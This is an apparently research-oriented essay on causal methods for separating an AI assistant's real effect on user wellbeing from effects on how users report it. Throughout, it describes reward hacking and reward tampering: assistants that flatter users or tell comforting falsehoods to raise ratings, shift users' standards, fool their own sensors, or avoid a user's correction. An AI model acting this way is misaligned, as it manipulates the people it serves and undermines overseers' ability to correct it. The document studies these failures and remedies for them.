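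Without random assignment, the study can't establish that any arrow runs from A. People whose lives are in order may find it easier to use AI deliberately, in which case W affects A. The contrast between time and deliberateness could also come partly from M, because time was measured from Claude's records, while the measure of deliberate use depends largely on how people see their own behaviour. As in the research on positive illusions, a habit of describing oneself favourably could raise reports of both deliberate use and wellbeing, but it can't affect a log of active minutes.

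Young adults reported the steepest decline in how capable they felt. They may be losing skills, or losing confidence in skills they still have. They may also be judging themselves by a new standard after watching Claude finish in seconds what used to take them an afternoon. If so, part of the decline is a reporting offset that makes them look worse off than they are. Testing their skills at both surveys would help distinguish a loss of ability from a change in how they rate their ability.

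## Can causal mediation analysis separate the two effects?

A randomised trial measures an assistant's effect on the wellbeing people report. Causal mediation analysis divides that effect into the part that passes through a chosen mediator and the part that bypasses it. If wellbeing is the mediator and the report is the outcome, the part that bypasses wellbeing is the reporting offset.

### Four kinds of effect

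In the invented sleep example, the assistant can compliment a user just before asking about life satisfaction. Let A be 1 if it pays the compliment and 0 if it does nothing. W(1) and W(0) stand for the wellbeing the user would have in each case, and R(a, w) for the answer they would give if the assistant took action a and their wellbeing were w. Statisticians call these quantities potential outcomes, because only some of them ever come about. For a user who starts at 6.0, the four effects are:

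| Effect | Definition | Size for the compliment |
|---|---|---|
| Total | R(1, W(1)) − R(0, W(0)) | 7.7 − 6.0 = 1.7 |
| Controlled direct, with wellbeing at 6.0 | R(1, 6.0) − R(0, 6.0) | 7.5 − 6.0 = 1.5 |
| Natural direct | R(1, W(0)) − R(0, W(0)) | 7.5 − 6.0 = 1.5 |
| Natural indirect | R(1, W(1)) − R(1, W(0)) | 7.7 − 7.5 = 0.2 |

A trial measures the total effect, averaged over everyone in it. The controlled direct effect holds everyone's wellbeing at the same level, which the analyst picks. The natural direct effect holds each person's wellbeing at the level it would have had without the compliment. The natural indirect effect keeps the compliment in place and changes only wellbeing, from its level without the compliment to its level with it. The two natural effects add up to the total effect.

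James Robins studied controlled direct effects as early as 1986, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). Robins and Sander Greenland introduced natural direct effects in 1992, and Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) extended the analysis to causal graphs in which effects need not be linear. Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches and works only in combination with aspirin. For a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, the natural direct effect is zero, because they would take no aspirin if they were not on the drug, and the drug doesn't work without it. If everyone has to take aspirin, the controlled direct effect is positive.

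Wellbeing reports raise a similar problem because the scale stops at 10. For a user who starts at 9.0, the compliment would raise wellbeing to 9.2 and add an offset of 1.5 to the report. The sum is 10.7, but the user can only answer 10, so the total effect is 1.0. The offset alone would also raise the report to 10, so the natural direct effect is 1.0 and the natural indirect effect is 0. Pearl's original version of the indirect effect leaves the compliment out and changes only wellbeing, which gives 0.2. An assistant rewarded according to the version in the table would get no reward for a real improvement in wellbeing. Away from the ends of the scale, the versions agree as long as the offset is the same at every level of wellbeing.

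### Differential measurement error

The direct effect here is the differential measurement error that put the compliment ahead of fixing the sleep problem. Hernán and Cole (2009), in *Causal Diagrams and Measurement Bias*, draw the true outcome and the measured outcome as separate variables and add a third for everything else that determines the measurement. The error in the outcome is differential if an arrow runs from the treatment to that third variable. For example, doctors who suspect that statins damage the liver may monitor patients on statins more closely, and will then find more liver problems in those patients even if the drug is harmless. In the wellbeing graph, W is the true outcome, R is the measured outcome and M is the third variable, so the arrow that makes the error differential is A→M.

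Such a graph shows the structure of a bias but not its size, as Hernán and Cole point out. It can sometimes show the direction of an effect, which Tyler VanderWeele and Hernán examined in 2012. If an action can bias answers only upward and the answers fall, wellbeing must have fallen. This reasoning doesn't help with the compliment, because upward bias and improved wellbeing both raise the answer.

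Wellbeing is an unusual mediator because nobody observes it, whereas researchers in most mediation studies measure the mediator. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) discusses an experiment in which 136 students watched a news story that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a matter of free speech or as a threat to public order. Researchers then asked the students how important they thought public order was (the mediator) and how far they would tolerate the Klan's speeches and rallies (the outcome). An analyst can therefore compare students who value public order equally and see what difference the news story still makes. The same comparison isn't possible for wellbeing, because nobody knows which users have equal wellbeing.

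### Why one report cannot settle the split

Each report is the user's wellbeing plus a reporting offset. If a trial with unlimited participants found that reports average 6.0 without the compliment and 7.7 with it, any changes in average wellbeing and offset that add up to 1.7 would fit. For example, wellbeing could fall by 0.3 while the offset rises by 2.0. More generally, in any explanation that fits the data, we can add any number c to the wellbeing of every complimented user and subtract c from their offset without changing a single report. The new explanation fits as well as the old one, so no calculation from the reports can favour either.

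If a user's answer is 7.7, their wellbeing could be anything from 0 (with an offset of 7.7) to 10 (with an offset of −2.3), because only the ends of the scale limit the possible values.

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. Researchers on quality of life use the term response shift for a change in the meaning of someone's self-evaluation. *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift* (Verdam, Oort and Sprangers, 2021) describes structural equation modelling as the most widely used way to look for it. The analyst treats the answers to several questions as signs of one underlying state and checks whether each question keeps the same relationship to that state over time. If a compliment raised the answers to three questions by 0.2 and the answer to a fourth by 1.7, the analyst would typically conclude that the state had improved by 0.2 and that the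 fourth question had shifted by 1.5. If it raised all four by 1.7, the analyst would find an improvement of 1.7 and no shift. The same pattern would appear if the compliment only made the person answer every question more generously, so the method can miss the kind of offset that matters most here.

The method also assumes that the state causes the answers, which isn't true of some questionnaires. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* (Franklin, Peasgood and Tennant, 2025) discusses how to draw such questionnaires in causal graphs, where it matters whether the items reflect a state or jointly make it up. For example, a user's score on the Insomnia Severity Index might improve only because they worry less. If worry is part of insomnia, they have really improved, but if the index is only meant to indicate how well people sleep, the better score contains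 an offset.

### Adding a second measure

To rule out the rival accounts, researchers need information that depends on wellbeing differently than the report does. The most direct source is a second measure that the assistant can influence only by changing wellbeing. Suppose friends who don't know about the compliment rate how users are doing, and their average rating rises from 6.0 to 6.2. If friends' ratings move one for one with wellbeing, then wellbeing rose by 0.2 and the other 1.5 points of the rise in the report are offset. If the ratings move only half as much as wellbeing, the same 0.2 rise in wellbeing would raise them by 0.1, and anyone who took that at face value would put the offset at 1.6.

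Ghassami, Yang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators* that researchers don't need a known scale if they have two imperfect measures of wellbeing. The action must affect the first measure, here the friend's rating, only through wellbeing. The action can affect the second measure directly, but once the action is known, that measure must be related to the report only through wellbeing. The second measure might be the number of days the user went out that week.

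The analyst first looks for a rule that turns complimented users' friends' ratings into predicted reports and is right on average at every number of days out. Without the second measure, random error in friends' ratings would make the rule too flat. In the sleep example, the rule is "friend's rating plus 1.5". The analyst then applies the rule to the users who got no compliment, whose friends' ratings average 6.0, and gets 7.5. This is R(1, W(0)), the answer people would give with the compliment but without its effect on their wellbeing. The natural direct effect is 7.5 − 6.0 = 1.5, and the natural indirect effect is 7.7 − 7.5 = 0.2. If friends' ratings moved half as much as wellbeing, the rule would be twice as steep and the results would be the same.

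The method fails if sociable people both go out more and answer more generously, because sociability would then also link days out to the report. Both measures must also vary enough with wellbeing. When they don't, the analyst may still be able to calculate a range of possible effects, as *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (2023) explains.

*Proximal Reconciliation of Conflicting Trials with Unmeasured Unblinding* (Xu, Olivas-Martinez and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to two trials of a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth. The Meis trial found that the injections lowered the share of births before 37 weeks by 18.6 percentage points. The larger PROLONG trial found no benefit. Pain at the injection site was more common in Meis (34% of patients) than in PROLONG (4%). In Meis, 31% of patients on the hormone reported swelling, against 15% on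 placebo. Perhaps people in Meis more often worked out who was getting the hormone, and patients or doctors then behaved differently.

Neither trial had recorded whether people guessed which treatment they were getting, so Xu and colleagues used injection-site reactions and prescriptions related to premature birth, such as drugs that delay labour, as proxies. The estimated natural direct effect was −19.2 points in Meis and 0.1 in PROLONG, almost the same as the total effects, so unblinding doesn't seem to explain the conflict between the trials. But the method requires that the hormone affect prescriptions only through people's guesses, and a hormone that prevented early labour would presumably also reduce the need for drugs to delay it.

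In those trials, anyone could check the outcome, and the hidden mediator was only a nuisance. Here the hidden variable is wellbeing itself, which is what matters. A second measure of wellbeing good enough for this method, such as friends' ratings, would be an obvious candidate to replace the report as the reward. The assistant might then learn to influence the friends' ratings directly, which the method assumes does not happen.

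### Randomising the timing or the message

Researchers could also randomise when the compliment comes. If half the users get it just before the questionnaire and half just after, the second group's answers average 6.0, because those users haven't been complimented when they answer. The difference between the groups is again 1.7. Treating the whole difference as offset assumes that a compliment can't make anyone better off within a minute, and overstates the offset by 0.2.

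It would help to add a third group that gets the compliment in the morning and the questionnaire in the evening. If the offset has worn off by evening but the gain in wellbeing hasn't, this group averages 6.2, which correctly gives a gain of 0.2 and an offset of 1.5. If half the gain has also worn off, the design wrongly gives 0.1 and 1.6. The design would not work for the comforting falsehood, because its effects on feeling and on answering may both last for weeks.

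Researchers could also manipulate how people answer. *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* (Loewinger, Stensrud and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for trials of psychedelics, randomising the drug and, separately, a message that raises or lowers patients' hopes. For instance, patients might also get fish oil and be told either that it may enhance the drug's antidepressant effect or that it may block that effect. Comparing the drug with the control among patients who heard the same message comes close to estimating a controlled direct effect with hope held fixed, though a message can't set everyone's hopes to the same level.

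To separate the compliment's two effects, researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of users that the assistant will never see their answers. If privacy removed the whole offset, the compliment would raise private answers by 0.2 and visible ones by 1.7. If it removed only 1.0 of the offset, private answers would rise by 0.7, and the design would overstate the gain in wellbeing.

Holding hope fixed doesn't separate the two effects, because it removes both the relief that hope brings and the more favourable answers. *Estimating Causal Treatment Effects in Placebo-Controlled Randomized Clinical Trials* (2026) has the same limitation. It proposes giving patients a placebo first, without telling them, and using the change in each patient's symptom score to measure how strongly they respond to expectation. That change can combine relief with more favourable answers.

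Loewinger and colleagues warn against a simpler analysis that compares drug and placebo separately among patients who think they got the drug and among those who don't. A consultant presented this kind of analysis to the US Food and Drug Administration in 2024 in support of MDMA therapy. But patients on placebo who think they got the drug may be unusually hopeful people who would have done well anyway. Comparing them with ordinary patients on the drug makes the drug look worse than it is. Loewinger and colleagues simulated a treatment that helped everyone, and the analysis made it appear harmful. An analyst who compared assistants only among users who thought their assistant was helping could make the same mistake.

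### Setting limits on the offset

Without extra data, researchers can try to put limits on the offset. If the compliment's offset lies between 0 and 1.6, the gain in wellbeing lies between 0.1 and 1.7, so the compliment did at least some good. If the upper limit is 2.0 instead, the compliment may have done harm.

Ranking two actions requires tighter limits on their offsets. Fixing the sleep problem raised reports by 1.0. If its offset could also be anywhere from 0 to 1.6, its effect on wellbeing lies between −0.6 and 1.0 and could be better or worse than the compliment's. If researchers knew that its offset was at most 0.2 and the compliment's was at least 1.0, fixing the sleep problem would raise wellbeing by at least 0.8 and the compliment by at most 0.7, so the sleep fix would rank higher.

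*Causal Effects in Blinded Trials* (Amador, Hudgens and Schwartz, 2026) shows that a trial may reveal little about conditions it didn't include. In a trial in New York schools, tooth decay stopped in 56% of children treated with silver diamine fluoride and in 46% of those who got sealants and fillings. The children didn't know which treatment they had received. Without further assumptions, the difference between the treatments if they had known could be anything from −100 to +100 percentage points. Assuming that the fluoride treatment does at least as well on average, whether or not children know what they got, only narrows the range to between 0 and +100.

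More specific assumptions can give narrower limits. *Nonparametric bounds for vaccine effects in randomized trials* (2025) derives such limits for trials in which side effects reveal who got the vaccine. One of its assumptions is that side effects can change the outcome only through what people believe they received.

Another approach is sensitivity analysis, in which researchers work out how large an error would have to be to change their conclusion. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* suggests it for experiments in which the treatment changes how people report, unless researchers know the size of the error and can correct for it. The compliment scores 0.7 higher than fixing the sleep problem on reported wellbeing, so the true order is reversed if the compliment's offset exceeds the sleep fix's by more than 0.7. Gallup's political questions changed answers by 0.6 on a scale of the same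 length, so a difference of 0.7 is quite plausible.

The same check works for the Flourish trial, where an offset of about a third of a standard deviation would explain the whole gain in positive feelings. That is a little over half the distortion that Hróbjartsson and colleagues found in unblinded patients' reports, though part of their figure was probably a real placebo benefit.

### If wellbeing were visible

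Splitting the effect would require assumptions that a trial can't guarantee, even if researchers could observe wellbeing. Imai and colleagues use an assumption called sequential ignorability, which has two parts. First, the action must be as good as random, which a trial ensures. Second, among people who got the same action and have the same recorded background, wellbeing must be as good as random too. In the Klan experiment, the researchers randomised the news story but not the students' attitudes, and conservative students may both care more about public order and have more sympathy for the Klan. Similarly, a sunny temperament may make people both happier and more generous with their ratings. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) notes that even randomisation can't enforce the second condition. Imai and colleagues add that researchers can't test sequential ignorability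 directly, and they recommend sensitivity analysis here too.

Natural effects raise a further difficulty because they depend on R(1, W(0)), the report someone would give if they got the compliment but had the wellbeing they would have had without it. Nobody is ever in that position, so the analyst has to assume that, among people with the same background, how someone would answer with the compliment is statistically unrelated to the wellbeing they would have without it. No experiment can check this cross-world assumption, because no one can be observed both with and without the compliment at the same time. Loewinger and colleagues think natural direct effects are unlikely to be identifiable in psychedelic trials and concentrate on controlled ones. Controlled and natural direct effects are the same if the offset doesn't depend on wellbeing, as in the sleep example, but that is a strong assumption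 about real people.

### A belief that feeds both routes

Even if researchers could observe and set every variable in the graph, they generally could not isolate the comforting falsehood's effect along A→B→W→R, because the false belief also feeds A→B→M→R. Isolating the first route would require the belief to have two values at once, the value it has after the falsehood for its influence on wellbeing and the value it would have had without the falsehood for its influence on answering. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) calls such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. The paper proves that experiments on the variables in the graph cannot in general determine the effect along the chosen route when there is a recanting witness, but can when there is none and the variables have no hidden common causes.

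Their medical example is AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. Experiments can determine how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without it, because headaches affect survival only through painkiller use. Experiments can't answer the same question about antibiotics, because pneumonia also affects survival directly.

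An invented case, adapted from their proof, shows what goes wrong. Users are either worried about their sleep, with a wellbeing of 6, or calm, with a wellbeing of 7. Calm users also answer by a more lenient standard, which adds a point to their answer if their wellbeing is 7 and nothing if it is 6. Worried users therefore answer 6 and calm users answer 8. The table shows two ways three equally large groups of users might react to the falsehood.

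| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First group | worried → calm | worried → worried |
| Second group | worried → calm | worried → calm |
| Third group | calm → worried | calm → calm |
| Average report | 6.67 → 7.33 | 6.67 → 7.33 |
| Average report if the falsehood affected wellbeing but not the standard | 6.67 | 7.00 |

In both worlds the falsehood raises the share of calm users from one third to two thirds, so a trial gives the same results in each, as does any experiment that makes users calm or worried by other means. But the route through wellbeing accounts for none of the rise in reports in World 1 and half of it in World 2. To tell the worlds apart, researchers would have to know how the same user would react both with and without the falsehood.

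Average wellbeing rises by a third of a point in both worlds. Anyone who could observe wellbeing could therefore reward that rise directly and would not need to divide up the report.

Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception. If the lenient standard added a point at every level of wellbeing, the last row of the table would be 7.00 in both worlds. Knowing that the falsehood never makes a calm user worried would also be enough, since that rules out World 1. Even without such assumptions, the problem affects only some routes. In the set-up that *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) describes, researchers can still determine the effects along the routes that avoid the witness, but can't separate the two that pass through it. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) uses proxies when nobody observes the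 witness, which is often the case with beliefs.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids the two-worlds language by describing a hypothetical treatment whose components each act along a separate route. A designer could separate the compliment's effects this way by moving the questionnaire to another day, which keeps the pleasant remark but removes most of its influence on the answer. The falsehood's effects can't be separated, because the same belief that lets the user stop worrying also changes the standard by which they answer.

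## When does a system have an incentive to influence the report?

Mediation analysis splits an effect into parts after an assistant has acted. A designer would rather know in advance which variables the assistant could influence to increase its reward, and can partly work this out from a causal graph before anyone collects data.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that also marks what the agent decides and what it is rewarded for. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show causal influence, while dotted arrows lead into a decision and show what the agent knows when it decides.

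*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. An agent that follows its best policy has this incentive on a variable X if choosing separately how its decision affects X, while everything else stayed the same, would change its expected reward. In mediation analysis, this means that the decision has a natural indirect effect on the reward through X.

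Under the graphical test, a diagram allows an incentive on X only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to the reward. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants good test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so there may be an incentive on attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer can't influence it, so there is no incentive on illness.

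If there is no such path, the decision cannot affect the reward through X, whatever the numbers are. If there is a path, the incentive may still be absent, because an arrow only means that one variable can depend on another. If students learn just as much at home, for instance, the lecturer has no reason to care about attendance. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot prove one. Carey and colleagues show that no test based on the graph alone could do better. For any qualifying path, they construct a case in which each variable copies the one before it, so the decision passes unchanged to the reward and the agent has an incentive to influence every variable on the path.

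Ruling out an incentive also gives only limited reassurance. The test ignores side effects, so an assistant rewarded for sleep recorded by a sensor might keep users at home in the evenings and make them lose friends, even though it has no incentive to affect their friendships. Carey and colleagues add that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. If a designer stopped rewarding questionnaire answers and rewarded the warmth of users' messages instead, the same flattery might still increase the assistant's reward.

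### The test applied to wellbeing

In the wellbeing graph, the assistant's action A is the decision and the report R is the reward. The user's beliefs (B), wellbeing (W) and reporting process (M) all lie on paths from A to R, so the diagram allows an incentive to influence each of them. It treats the incentive to improve someone's life the same as the incentive to change how they answer. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges that such diagrams can't compare the strength of incentives.

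In the sleep example, the assistant's best action is the compliment, which raises the report through both M and W. So the assistant has an incentive to influence both, but the incentive is worth 1.5 for M and only 0.2 for W.

There is an incentive on B even though the compliment does not change the user's beliefs about sleep. If the assistant could combine the compliment with the belief that the comforting falsehood produces, and their effects added up, the report would reach 8.9 instead of 7.7. An incentive in this sense therefore does not predict what the agent will do. The incentives also depend on the user. If a user answers 10 whatever happens, the assistant has no reason to influence anything.

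An agent's incentive to influence the report can depend on how far ahead it plans. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, a user who hates being shown conspiracy theories and rates the experience at −100. Once he becomes a believer, he rates it at +100 each time, so converting him breaks even after two steps and produces a net gain from the third. The paper also proves a more general result for cases where a person can change only once, and permanently. If the changed person gives a higher average reward than any policy could earn by leaving them unchanged, then every optimal policy changes them, provided the agent plans far enough ahead. Lowering a user's expectations could fit this pattern, because some unpleasant conversations at first could lead to years of higher ratings.

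Short planning horizons aren't safe either. The compliment raises the report within a minute, so even a system that plans only that far ahead has an incentive to give it. Clickbait gets a click immediately and loses the user's trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

The incentive also depends on whether the report is the reward or only a source of information. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) separates these cases with the example of a fitness tracker. The system has a reason to influence the user's physical activity directly, but its only reason to influence the step count is to make it more informative. Likewise, if a wellbeing report only helped the assistant decide what to do, and affected the reward in no other way, the assistant's only reason to influence the report would be to make it more informative.

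### Intended and implemented rewards

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when an agent has reason to interfere with the process that produces its reward. They distinguish the intended reward function, which encourages the task the designer has in mind, from the implemented one, which produces the rewards the agent gets. Both turn the state of the world into a number:

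- intended reward at time t: R(Sₜ; Θ*)
- implemented reward at time t: R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Here Sₜ is the state of the world, Θ* stands for the intended function's fixed settings, and Θₜ stands for the implemented function's settings, which can change. The designer hopes that Θₜ matches Θ*, or eventually will, as long as certain conditions hold. One condition might be that the agent doesn't rewrite the program. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail.

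The most direct way to tamper with a reward function is to edit its code. Some versions of a Super Mario game let a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves, so a capable agent could in principle set its own score. Feedback tampering is less direct. Designers often train reward functions on people's feedback, so an agent that distorts the feedback also changes Θₜ. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat feedback tampering as a case of reward-function tampering.

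Input tampering leaves the reward function unchanged but gives it false information. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have reached its destination, so it stops driving before it gets there.

### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The implemented reward function has one setting for rocks and one for diamonds, each either +1 or −1. By mistake, it starts with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds.

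If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects both settings. Each setting also has its own square, and stepping on it flips that setting's sign. The designer is relying on the agent not to walk around the user or step on the settings.

A standard agent does best by making the two settings +1 and then collecting both rocks and diamonds. The diagram shows how this can increase its reward. A path runs from the agent's first action through the next reward function to later rewards, which is the same form as A→M→R.

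In a second version of the grid, the agent's view covers only four squares near it, and its reward function uses the same view. The agent can step on a special square to stick a picture of a diamond over part of this view, and the picture stays there as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

### Changing the judge or the evidence

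A wellbeing assistant's reward function includes the user, who turns the state of the world, here their own life, into a number. Changing how they judge their life corresponds to reward-function tampering. The compliment does this for a few minutes, and talking someone into expecting less may do it for years. Changing what they know about their life corresponds to input tampering. The user who hears that poor sleep is harmless may judge by the same standards, but from false information.

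The match is imperfect because a person's beliefs are also part of their life. So whether the falsehood's effect on the user's feelings counts as tampering depends on how one resolves the dispute over gains from false beliefs. A camera doesn't raise this problem, because a picture stuck to its lens doesn't change how many diamonds there are.

The designer also has to say which changes are acceptable. Everitt and colleagues allow for an intended range of variation, since an agent can change its view by turning its head without tampering with anything. Showing a user an accurate record of their sleep seems equally acceptable. Changes to the standards by which people judge their lives are harder to classify. A therapist who helps a patient stop judging their life by their work is changing the reward function, but at the patient's request.

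### Remedies for false inputs

Everitt and colleagues offer two remedies for input tampering. The first is to make the reward depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a suitable reward function must exist, because the function can reward the agent only while the agent follows that policy. In the second grid, it would reward one step up, one step to the right and then standing still. Knowing that such a function exists isn't enough for a designer, since anyone who knew the right policy in the detail needed to write the function could program the policy directly.

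A looser version could still help a wellbeing assistant. A scorer who read the conversation log could see what the assistant told the user before a high score and refuse to reward an obvious lie. The scorer would find it harder to catch an assistant that told the user only welcome truths.

The second remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to make the reward depend on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has covered its camera with fake diamonds has enough information to work out that the goal area is empty. Similarly, an assistant that tells a comforting falsehood can know that the user's sleep hasn't improved.

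But the reward function has to read the agent's beliefs correctly. A model might store 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), then store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9) after an update. If the reward function stayed the same, it would then reward the opposite of what it did before.

The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal the truth. They do in the grid because adding a fifth fake object clears the camera, so a model trained to predict future views predicts better if it tracks the real diamonds. For sleep, a sensor could provide this information. Wellbeing has no such check, so a model trained only to predict users' answers never needs to distinguish wellbeing from a lasting offset in how users report it.

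### Scoring the future by today's standards

Everitt and colleagues discuss a way to prevent tampering with the reward function itself. They call it current-reward-function optimisation, and the idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent predicts possible futures and scores them all with its current reward function. At time k it maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over later times t, whereas a standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ). Making the future reward function more generous therefore does not increase the total that the agent maximises at time k.

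If the agent's reward function changes tomorrow, the agent will plan with the new one and may remove the rocks it gathered today. One variant of the agent takes this into account, so it has reason to preserve its present reward function so that its later actions serve its present goal. The other variant plans as if it would always use today's function, which makes it indifferent to changes in it. The table shows what each agent does in a simplified grid with one rock and one diamond.

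| Agent | Final settings (rock, diamond) | What it brings to the goal area | Reward it gets per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1, +1 | Both | 2 | 0 |
| Preserves its reward function | +1, −1 | The rock | 1 | −1 |
| Indifferent to changes | −1, +1 | The diamond | 1 | 1 |

The preserving agent avoids the user and carries on with the mistaken goal. The indifferent agent neither avoids the user nor seeks a correction, and it gets one because the user is on its way. Which variant is preferable depends on whether the designer is more worried about accidental changes to the reward function or about being unable to change it. (The paper also discusses direct learning and counterfactual reward functions, which let an agent plan for corrections.)

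In the sleep example, this approach would put the three actions in the right order, because the assistant would hold M fixed when planning and so rank them by wellbeing. But the assistant would need to know things about the user that nobody observes.

Keeping to a person's present standards can also harm that person. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, approves of at the start and then maximises that. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining it now and then may not help, because by then Charlie may repeat the same preferences.

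Scoring by present standards also doesn't guarantee that the standards will stay the same. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that scores the future by this ambition will push Derek to pursue it. Derek then comes to hate the life of a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still scores by his original ambition.

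### A test in software

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned current-reward-function optimisation into a working training method. The agent keeps a learned estimate of how much reward each policy brings. When an experience brings a reward the agent didn't predict, it simulates further training with and without that experience and scores the two resulting policies with its current estimate. It learns from the experience only if doing so doesn't lower the score.

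In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the reward for each rock from −1 to +10. Across this and six other tasks, with ten runs of each, ordinary learners exploited the flawed rewards, while the new method did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

Suppose an assistant trained this way already fixes users' sleep problems. It correctly estimates that this leaves users at 7.0 and that compliments would leave them at 6.2. If a user then answers 7.7 after a compliment, the assistant would discard the experience, because learning from it would shift the assistant towards compliments, which it currently rates below fixing sleep. But it could discard a real improvement for the same reason. If it wrongly believed that exercise does nothing, it would also discard an answer of 8 from a user who took up running.

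Opryshko and colleagues prove that the method rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than twice the error in the agent's estimate. Switching from fixing sleep to giving compliments lowers wellbeing by 0.8 points, so the guarantee rules out this switch only if the error is below 0.4. Gallup's political questions have a larger effect than that. Errors that affect both policies equally cancel out, so the method may work better than the guarantee implies.

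The method also needs initial data in which the agent hasn't exploited anything. In one task, 300 training steps on such data were enough, but without any, the method did no better than ordinary learning. For wellbeing, the data might be reports collected before people started using the assistant. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor initial estimate can entrench bad preferences. Another requirement, accurate beliefs, is supported by a task set in a simulated garden, where a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. The method prevented the agent from exploiting the bucket only when the researchers supplied a model of the garden that remained accurate despite the bucket.

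### Three assumptions and a human reporter

These experiments didn't include a person whose judgment could change. Everitt and colleagues' case for current-reward-function optimisation rests on three assumptions about the reward function:

- It is private to the agent, which means that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It is uninformative about the world, which means that it doesn't help to predict what will happen next once the agent knows the present state and its own action.
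- It is based on states alone, which means that it scores how the world is at each moment, whatever the reward function is at that moment.

All three assumptions are needed to show that the preserving agent has no reason to influence its reward function except to preserve it. Only the first and third are needed to show that the indifferent agent has no reason to influence its reward function at all. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) uses an earlier version of these assumptions, called modification independence, and describes part of it as reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. A program on a protected computer may have such integrity, but this is much less plausible for a person who talks to the assistant every day.

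People's judgments help predict what they will do. Someone who has begun to judge their job harshly is more likely to resign, and an assistant that knows about this judgment can plan better. A preserving assistant might therefore have reason to change a user's judgment to learn from the reaction, for example by suggesting that their marriage sounds unhappy and seeing what they do. The indifferent variant avoids this problem because it plans as if it would never see the later reward functions.

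People don't judge their lives by states alone either, because they also care how they will judge things in future. Someone may want to become less envious, or dread becoming content with a dull life. Carroll and colleagues note that their model can't directly express such preferences about preferences. If a person's current standards include one, changing their future standards can score well by the current ones. The person may want this change, as the therapy patient does. The assumption fails more completely on Sumner's theory, because a person's judgment of their life is part of their wellbeing. The assistant therefore can't score the life without including the judgment.

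The privacy assumption's failure is the most serious, because both variants need the assumption and people's standards and beliefs clearly guide what they do. Learning about colleagues' pay made low-paid university staff more inclined to look for another job, and discontent led the women in Andhra Pradesh to press their officials. In a graph with dated variables, today's beliefs and standards affect what the user does, which affects tomorrow's wellbeing. A path therefore runs from the assistant's action through the user's judgment to the reward, even when all scoring uses today's standards.

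Suppose a user cares a great deal about their career, and an assistant scores the future by the user's current standards. The assistant gains nothing from making the user answer the questionnaire more generously. But if it persuades them that rest and friendship are a waste of time, they may work harder and get promoted, which counts as a success by those standards. The assistant then has an incentive to change how the user judges their life, because the new judgment changes what the user does.

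An engineer can protect a program's reward function by cutting its connections to everything except the agent. Doing the same for a user would stop their view of their own life from affecting how they live it.

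## Does asking about actions not taken remove the incentive?

Nobody can isolate a user's judgment from an assistant's influence, but a designer can change which action a rating counts towards. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to do this. Its opening example is a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and learns to maximise the satisfaction they report. Such an assistant may change the user's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, or encourage a habit of giving high ratings.

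Under decoupled approval, the user rates possible actions by how good an idea each one seems, taking long-term effects into account, rather than reporting how life is going. The assistant picks the action it asks about separately from the one it takes, so it often gets a rating for something it hasn't done.

### Separating the action from the question

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The assistant observes the situation.
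2. It samples an action from its current policy and, independently, samples a query from the same policy. The query is the action it will ask about.
3. It takes the action, and the user rates the query.
4. Training makes the query more likely in that situation, and the higher the rating, the bigger the increase. The action taken gets no credit for the rating.

The assistant maximises only the current rating, not later ones, because an accurate rating already accounts for the long term. Ordinary approval training is the same except that the action being rated is always the one the assistant has just taken, so the action and the rating are coupled.

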